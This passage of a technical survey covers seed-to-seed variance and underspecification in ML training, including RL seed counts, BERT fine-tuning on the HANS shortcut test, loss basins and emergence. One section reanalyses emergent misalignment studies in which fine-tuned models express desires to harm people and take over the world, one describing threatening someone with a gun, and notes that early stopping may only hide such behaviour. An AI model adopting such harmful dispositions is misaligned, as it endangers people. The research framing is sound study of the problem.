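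A small $p$-value shows that a difference exists, but the difference may be too small to matter. A standard deviation of 0.18 points on ObjectNet would rarely affect a decision, but the 2.4-point standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images could. With 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, sampling noise can contribute a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.197 \times 0.803 / 50{,}000}$, or about 0.18 points. That accounts for less than 1% of the observed variance, so nearly all of the variance reflects real differences between runs.

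In the dermatology test, accuracy varied more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four skin types ($p = 0.03$). Four tests would produce at least one $p$-value that low about 11% of the time even if all the variation were due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

These findings are a good reason not to read much into small in-distribution differences, but they don't undermine the case for underspecification. Runs that differ only in seed can have similar accuracy and still behave differently. After long training, pairs of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about 5% of test images, although their true accuracies were nearly equal.

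The decomposition also works for behaviors other than errors. In the maze, $\text{err}_{x,y}(h)$ could be 1 when the mouse goes to the gem and 0 when it goes to the line. If every policy had a 50% chance of choosing the gem in each of 50 test mazes, the share of gem choices would vary between policies with a standard deviation of about 7 points, entirely because of noise. If half of the policies always chose the gem and half always chose the line, the standard deviation would be 50 points, and all of the variation would come from real differences between policies.

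### Attempts, maps and seeds in RL

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, but an RL policy that samples its actions can succeed in a maze on one attempt and fail on the next, which adds another source of noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources separately in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and it sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained two networks, one with memory and a smaller one without, on the same 30 seeds. Each trained policy then played a set of 64 test maps four times with its weights unchanged.

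The analysis writes the result of seed $s$ on map $m$ in repetition $r$ as

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how much better or worse the seed's policy is in general, and $b_m$ is how easy the map is for everyone. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ covers maps that suit one seed's policy better than another's, and $e_{smr}$ is the luck of a single attempt. When all policies play the same $M$ maps once each, the map effect cancels between them, and the variance of their scores is

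$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{M}.$$

For the network without memory, the estimates give:

| Source | Variance per attempt | Contribution over 64 maps | Share of $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Luck of the attempt | 0.1313 | 0.0021 | 37% |

The real seed effect has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0032}$, or about 5.7 percentage points in success rate. For the network with memory, luck accounts for only 16% of the variance, so adding seeds would help far more than adding attempts.

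The reverse holds for a common yes-or-no summary of training. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as "acquired" if a policy reached at least 75% success at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the saved policies changed this label for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and 76% of the variance in the label was evaluation noise. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two networks takes 11 seeds when measured by final success and 93 when measured by the share of runs that acquire the task.

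When the question is about new maps, more seeds or attempts can't make up for having too few maps. With 64 maps, the map effect alone gives the memory-free network's average a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points, no matter how many seeds Reveron-Fonseca trains. Reducing that part of the margin to ±5 points would take about 140 maps. A developer who wants to forecast off-distribution behavior has the same problem with stress tests, since a few test conditions give little information about conditions in general.

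Trials on physical robots are hard to repeat many times. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* trained its policies by imitation instead of RL and tested each one on putting a green ball in a basket from ten fixed starting arrangements. In twelve cases, it tested the same trained policy twice on all ten arrangements. From the first test to the second, 40 of the 120 outcomes changed between success and failure, compared with an expected 44 if every attempt were an independent draw at the policy's average success rate. Two sets of ten attempts have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

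A more specific measurement can reveal differences that success counts leave unclear. Four runs of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot model, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten attempts, which is borderline evidence that the seeds differ ($p = 0.057$). The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts, which is much stronger evidence ($p = 0.001$). Once the arm did start, the runs succeeded at similar rates.

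### How many runs researchers use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which ten policies were trained with the same recipe to make a simulated animal run. The researchers split the policies into two groups of five, and the group averages differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms ($p = 0.0016$). When both groups come from the same recipe, a valid test gives a value that low only about once in 600 tries. This test probably overstated the evidence, because it used scores from the whole of training, and successive scores from one run are not independent. Still, the experiment showed that an average of five runs can be very misleading. The paper also criticized studies that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

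*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up the question of how many runs a comparison needs. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds and the true difference between two recipes is $\delta$, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each recipe, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98.

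More test questions can't replace training runs with different seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compares language models after RL with up to 32 seeds, notes that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* estimates that seed-to-seed variation of just 1% makes claims based on 1-point differences unreliable at any test size, and that a confident claim requires a difference of more than 3 points.

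Most RL researchers don't have the compute for that many runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically used 3 to 10. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and showed that the usual summary, the median score over games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. They recommended reporting interval estimates instead of single numbers, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

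The interquartile mean estimates the score of a typical run well, but it discards the unusual runs that matter most when rare failures are the concern. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended performance profiles, which show the share of runs scoring above each threshold and so keep the bad runs visible.

Practice has improved somewhat. The review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) reports that 5 to 20 runs are now standard, usually with a mean and standard deviation. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer ran five seeds for each setting and reported the interquartile mean, which with five seeds is the average of the middle three.

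A small sample can also make the results look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, compared intervals from different numbers of seeds. On average, the interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

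### What a few good runs can rule out

Suppose a developer trains $n$ policies with one recipe and all of them behave well. If the true share of bad runs is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $q$ gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all good | Upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
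| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples the bound is close to $3/n$. Five good runs, a typical number in published RL work, are compatible with a recipe that goes wrong almost half the time. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) ran 50 seeds, all of which succeeded, and gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new seed succeeds. The formula above gives an upper bound of 5.8% bad runs instead of 7.1%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found outliers among 512 maze agents that a study of ten agents could easily have missed.

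The bound assumes that the test never passes a bad run. If the test catches a bad run only half the time, the chance of seeing no problem in $n$ runs becomes $(1-q/2)^n$, and the bound doubles. Five clean results are then consistent with up to 90% of runs being bad, and 59 with up to 10%. The bound also applies only to the recipe that produced the runs. Fifty-nine good fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint don't limit how often fine-tuning could go wrong from another checkpoint, even one pretrained in the same way with a different seed.

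## Fine-tuned language models that test alike and generalize differently

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned one released BERT checkpoint 100 times for the same task. The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, but some relied on a crude shortcut much more than others.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection drawn from many kinds of English text. McCoy and colleagues put a small untrained classifier on top of BERT and trained both parts for three passes through the data. The random seed determined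 only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples.

On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Even if all the runs were equally good, that much disagreement could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.19 points, which would put the best and worst of 100 runs about 0.9 points apart. Most of the 1.2-point range could therefore be measurement noise.

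### The word-overlap shortcut

In ordinary text, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually true. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him." A model can therefore do well on such pairs by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. This shortcut fails when the same words describe a different event, as with "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor."

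McCoy and colleagues tested their models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut and two related ones. The table shows results for pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS has only two labels, for whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis, so guessing would score 50%.

| Premise → hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
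|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
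| The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

On the swapped sentences in the first row, the worst run answered "entailed" every time, and the best scored 66.2%. Measurement noise can't explain the gap, because even a test with only 100 swapped pairs would have a noise standard deviation of at most 4 points. The runs differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, and even the best hadn't reliably learned the difference between subject and object, since it was wrong on a third of the pairs.

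The same recipe can also fail predictably, as it does on the passive sentences in the last row, where no run scored above 4%. By the bound for a set of runs with no exceptions, at most about 3% of future runs should score higher than that, at 95% confidence. A developer can forecast, without training another model, that a new run will fail on these passives, but can give only a wide range for its score on the swapped sentences.

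All 100 runs scored at least 99% on passive pairs for which the shortcut gives the right answer, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors." A developer who tested only these pairs might conclude that the models understand the passive voice.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that a run could equally well reach, so the initial weights and data order easily affect which one it does reach. MNLI contains some counterexamples to the shortcut. In one, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the names. All 100 runs got this pair wrong. Such pairs are probably too rare for the standard score to show which runs rely less on the shortcut.

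Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks whose designers deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data, but MNLI was not designed to be ambiguous in this way. McCoy and colleagues also expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues made that comparison possible by pretraining BERT five times.

### Failed training and different generalization

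Researchers often call fine-tuning "unstable" when scores vary between seeds, but a run can score low either because it failed to learn the task at all or because it learned the training examples and generalized from them differently from other runs.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) made the effect of seeds on fine-tuning widely known with *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, using different combinations of data order and initial weights for the final layer. The final layer contained only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, but its initial weights contributed about as much to the variation in scores as the data order did. On the smaller datasets, some runs diverged and almost always gave the most common answer.

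The best run on RTE, a small inference task, scored 77.3%, compared with 70.0% in earlier published work with the same model. The validation set had only 277 examples. At 70% accuracy, Jordan's formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the highest-scoring of 625 equally good runs would score about 7 points above the average. Much of the gain from searching through seeds could therefore be chance on that validation set.

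Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, examined the failed runs. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers became extremely small, so those layers hardly changed. The training loss stayed close to $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a 50% probability. These runs had low test scores because they never learned the training examples, not because they generalized poorly.

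Part of the cause was a detail of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so Adam normally corrects for this at the beginning of training. The correction multiplies the learning rate at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t},$$

where $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ control how slowly the averages forget. The factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. The original BERT recipe left it out, which makes the tenth update more than six times as large for the same running averages.

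Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. The table compares 25 seeds under each recipe. RTE is scored by accuracy and the other two tasks by different measures, all out of 100.

| Task | Original recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Revised recipe: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
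| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The instability depended more on the number of updates than on the small size of the dataset, which had seemed to be the cause. When Mosbach and colleagues cut the training data to 1,000 examples and kept three passes over the data, many runs failed. Almost none failed when they trained on the same examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have given.

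Even among successful runs, models with nearly the same training loss had noticeably different accuracy on held-out data. Mosbach and colleagues present their recipe as a remedy for both this variation and failed training, but the evidence is much stronger for failed training. On RTE, which has 278 held-out examples, Jordan's formula implies that noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so most of the 2.7-point standard deviation that remains with the recipe may not reflect real differences between models.

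Mosbach and colleagues also measured stability only on held-out data from the training distribution. McCoy and colleagues used BERT-base, a smaller model in which Mosbach and colleagues found no such instability, and none of the 100 runs failed to train. The revised recipe would therefore have had no failed runs to fix in that experiment, and these results don't show that it would make the runs agree on swapped sentences.

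Developers can spot a failed run from its training loss and discard it, but a run that has learned the word-overlap shortcut looks normal during training and on the standard test.

### Larger models and more behaviors

Fine-tuned language models can have similar accuracy but disagree on individual examples, as Jordan's image classifiers do. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) therefore recommends also measuring differences in the models' predictions and internal representations, especially when accuracy is stable.

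In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found that copies of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points over five seeds, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, two runs disagreed on about 21%.

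RoBERTa-large is small by current standards. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied two larger models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much of a resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the amount should exceed 74%. The bias score is the normalized difference between the model's answers to the two versions.

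Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the comparison did not separate seed variance from measurement noise.

Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. The resulting bias patterns depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and pretraining data, so this comparison provides little evidence of how much the pretraining seed matters.

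Yang and Park (2026) isolated the effect of the pretraining seed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using a small artificial task about the positions of cities. They pretrained 278 models and fine-tuned each one on questions about cities within the same region. Accuracy on questions that combined cities from different regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pretraining losses were within a 5% band. The fine-tuning seed had a large effect only on checkpoints that were borderline for this kind of generalization. BERT may be similarly borderline for swapped sentences, which would explain why the fine-tuning seed had a large effect on its results for those sentences but little effect for passives.

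Many developers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated one LoRA recipe, changing only the initial values of some added weights and the data order. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test items.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

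In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model with LoRA on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They planned two seeds per model, but one model has results for only one seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1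 model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

The effect is the average score after secure-code training minus the average after insecure-code training, so a positive number means the model scored lower after insecure-code training. Two models had a significant positive effect with both seeds, and three had one with only one seed. Six models had no significant positive effect with either seed, and neither did the model trained with a single seed. The table shows the five models with a significant positive effect and one of the six.

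| Model | First seed | Second seed | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 ($p < 0.001$) | 4.42 ($p < 0.001$) | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 ($p < 0.001$) | 1.21 ($p < 0.001$) | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 ($p = 0.051$) | 2.06 ($p < 0.001$) | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 ($p = 0.205$) | 2.29 ($p = 0.010$) | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 ($p = 0.192$) | 1.00 ($p < 0.001$) | 0.66 |
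| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 ($p = 0.057$) | −0.37 ($p = 0.038$) | 0.70 |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the three models with one significant result as inconsistent. These results don't show that the seed decides whether the models become misaligned. The first Llama-3.1-70B run missed the 0.05 significance threshold by only 0.001, and finding out whether two seeds differ requires testing the gap between them.

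The published numbers allow a rough test of whether the seeds differ. For the first Llama-3.1-70B run, $p = 0.051$ puts the effect about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is $0.99/1.95 \approx 0.51$. If the second run has the same standard error, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.51 \approx 0.72$. The gap of 1.07 is then only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. By the same method, the gaps for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base are 0.7 and 1.8 standard errors. By this test, the difference between seeds is not significant for any of the three models.

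Among the models for which this calculation works, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as a model without emergent misalignment, shows the strongest evidence of a difference. Its two effects have opposite signs and differ by about 2.8 standard errors. Even this is weak evidence, because at least one gap that large would appear by chance among 11 models about 5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two "consistent" models, has the largest gap in points, but its effects are so large that both are still significant.

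This calculation treats the two seeds' measurements as independent, but both seeds used the same sentences, so comparing the seeds sentence by sentence could detect smaller differences. A gap can also come from the secure-code control, which is itself a trained model.

The negative results also vary in strength. For GPT-OSS-20B, the first seed's effect was −1.46 with $p = 0.151$, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. An effect smaller than about 2 points on the 10-point scale would probably not have been significant.

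Even with perfect measurements, two runs are too few to estimate how often a particular recipe produces a misaligned model. If neither run shows emergent misalignment, up to 78% of the recipe's runs could still have it, at 95% confidence, and if both do, the share could be as low as 22%. The experiment still gives useful evidence about the average effect in larger and smaller models.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

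Schreiber and Goldstein also tested saved checkpoints from the seven insecure-code runs with a significant effect. In each run, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code control. On average, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by then. In five of the seven runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

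The right stopping point can vary between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the latest acceptable checkpoint was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who reused the first run's stopping point for the second might stop too late. Part of this difference could be measurement noise. A checkpoint counts as safe whenever $p \geq 0.05$, so a small or noisy test will pass checkpoints that a larger test would reject.

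Early stopping may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein added instructions designed to bring out bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code control. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its control.

The method did not work for fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned according to the same test, and none could keep 90% of its training progress, measured by the loss, without a significant effect. Many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so reckless medical advice is much closer to them than insecure code is. Here the training data largely determine the outcome, so a developer can expect misalignment without knowing the seed.

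### Changes to the data and the test

Small changes to the training data can matter as much as an obvious change to the training recipe. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content in different formats. For example, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a function that returned it, and insecure code into answers to someone asking for help. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so the size of any one drop is uncertain, but the rate fell for every model and dataset they tested.

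The length of the training answers can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice. The safe answers were at first much longer than the risky ones. With these data, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and later training on risky advice did not undo it. Once they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

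Format and length are part of the recipe, even if a developer doesn't think of them as choices. Two teams that both say they fine-tuned on "bad medical advice" may have used different recipes, so a difference between their results is not evidence of seed variance.

The measured rate also depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code lowered GPT-4o's alignment score by 11.7 points on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues highlighted, but by only 6.5 points on a broader set of 48. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of these behaviors. Two runs with the same overall rate may therefore pose different risks.

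Repeated training won't necessarily produce a well-behaved model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to fit the training data equally well without causing broad misalignment. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. These schedules may have missed such solutions, but the result gives developers more reason to change the training data than to try another seed.

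## When and how runs of one recipe separate during training

A test score at the end of training can show that two runs differ, but not when they separated. To find out when, researchers compare the weights of different runs, or repeat a run with a tiny change at a chosen point in training.

### Basins and the interpolation test

The loss landscape is a network's training loss plotted as height against its weights, so training moves downhill from the starting weights. A basin is a region of low loss in which the loss also stays low along the straight line between any two networks.

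To check whether two trained networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ share a basin, a researcher mixes their weights in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The barrier is the largest rise in loss along the line, compared with the same mixture of the two networks' own losses:

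$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 1.5, the loss barrier between them is at least 1.4, and they are in different basins.

Two networks can have a barrier between them and still behave identically. Take a network with two neurons,

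$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x) + \max(0, w_2 x).$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. It does the same with $w_1 = -1$ and $w_2 = 1$, because the neurons have only swapped places. But averaging the two sets of weights gives $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

The same thing happens in larger networks. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared all 1,225 pairs among 50 networks that were each about 99% accurate on the same task. Every pair had a large barrier, and the lowest accuracy on the line between two networks ranged from 11% to 82%. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks usually have a low barrier between them only if they share early training or if their neurons are reordered to match. A barrier is therefore more informative for runs that begin from the same weights,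 since their neurons start in the same order.

### A small change at a chosen moment

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive training is to a small change at different times. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network up to step $t$.
2. Copy it and make a small random change to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end on the same batches in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic.
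4. Measure the barrier between the two final networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two final networks were identical, so any difference between them comes from that change. The main experiments trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps.

| When the weights changed | Effect on the final networks |
|---|---|
| At the start | A change of 0.01% of the initial weights' size produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough |
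| After 0.5% of training (125 steps) | The same changes produced much smaller barriers |
| After 50% of training | Only a very large change, about 10% of the initial size, produced any barrier |

The single-weight change was well below the level of hardware noise. Rounding differences on a nondeterministic GPU could therefore, on their own, send two runs with the same seed into different basins.

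The name comes from chaos theory, in which a tiny disturbance grows exponentially. In these experiments, neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially. A wider, shallower network with a slower learning-rate warmup was less sensitive, but the earliest changes still produced barriers.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. They used a matching method from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which looks for the order that brings two networks' weights closest together. Matching did not lower the barriers, and pairs with higher barriers had less similar internal representations. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still remove the barriers. The evidence is indirect because it comes from weights, losses and representations, not off-distribution behavior.

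Long training on the same data doesn't necessarily remove early differences. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks from identical weights on handwritten digits. One network learned 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits. After 50,000 shared updates, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average, but they disagreed on 2.9% of test images, close to the maximum of 3.2% possible given their accuracies. Swapping the order of the digit groups is a much bigger intervention than changing a seed, and this part of the study had only five pairs.

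### Starting from pretrained weights

Pretrained networks were far less sensitive than randomly initialized ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, changes of up to 1% left no measurable barrier between the two copies. The copies still ended up at different points in the same basin, with a final distance between them of about 39 after a change of 0.001% and about 40 after a change of 1%.

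More pretraining did not always make language models more stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a re-creation of BERT on five tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on math problems. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so small differences between checkpoints may not be reliable.

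Earlier changes led to larger barriers between runs, both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. Starting every run from the same checkpoint removes one source of early randomness, but differences in the first fine-tuning steps can still separate the runs.

### The two basins of the 100 BERTs

Fine-tuning runs can also reach different basins without any artificial change. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues, which had almost the same accuracy on the standard test. They measured the loss on 512 ordinary test examples along the line between every pair of models, then grouped the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of each line.

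The models fell into two groups:

| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the shortcut score (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as treating a sentence like an unordered set of words, and the larger group as using syntax. The larger group still got 70% of these pairs wrong. It also tended to assume that a sentence entails any complete phrase inside it, for example, that "If the judge called, the doctor left" entails that the judge called. The smaller group did better on such examples, so neither basin corresponds to a fully correct rule.

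The table's figures imply that group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in the shortcut score. A run in the smaller group will almost certainly do badly, but scores in the larger group vary widely. Reordered neurons probably don't explain the barriers, since the method from *Git Re-Basin* found that the neurons already matched.

To see whether runs could change groups, Juneja and colleagues compared 100 models at three stages of fine-tuning on another task, recognizing duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary between groups drifted toward the larger one, while those deep inside either group moved further in. An early check might therefore show which group a run will end in. On this task, though, the two groups behaved similarly, with average scores of 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on questions with rearranged words.

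Not every recipe produces such clear groups. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed none. On a grammar task, only one of 48 BERT models was separate from the rest, and it generalized better than the others. Training BERT's new classifier layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model made the barriers much smaller. The two MNLI groups are separate only along straight lines, because a curved path of nearly constant loss connects them. Many models on that path do badly on the word-overlap test, so low training loss alone doesn't explain why most runs end up in the better group.

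The two groups differ mainly in their last layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap test and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced accuracy on ordinary examples if the join was in the first three quarters of the network. Later joins between the groups clearly reduced accuracy, while those within a group still had little effect. Ordinary examples could therefore reveal a difference that the standard accuracy score had missed, although the researchers already knew which models to compare.

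### Skills that only some runs learn

Some runs of a recipe learn a skill that other runs never learn. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, connected this to emergence, the sudden appearance of a skill as models get larger. Studies of emergence usually train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs.

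Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs did well and another did badly, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A series with one run per size can still show a sudden jump if one model happens to land in the low group and the next in the high group.

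In another experiment, as in the maze with the yellow line, models learned from examples that fit two rules. The task was to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" and the other gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" The training set included sentences with this nested structure, which favor the correct rule, and sentences that favor the other. But questions on which the rules disagree appeared only in the off-distribution test. With 80 seeds and a mix in which 90% of the sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on that test. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

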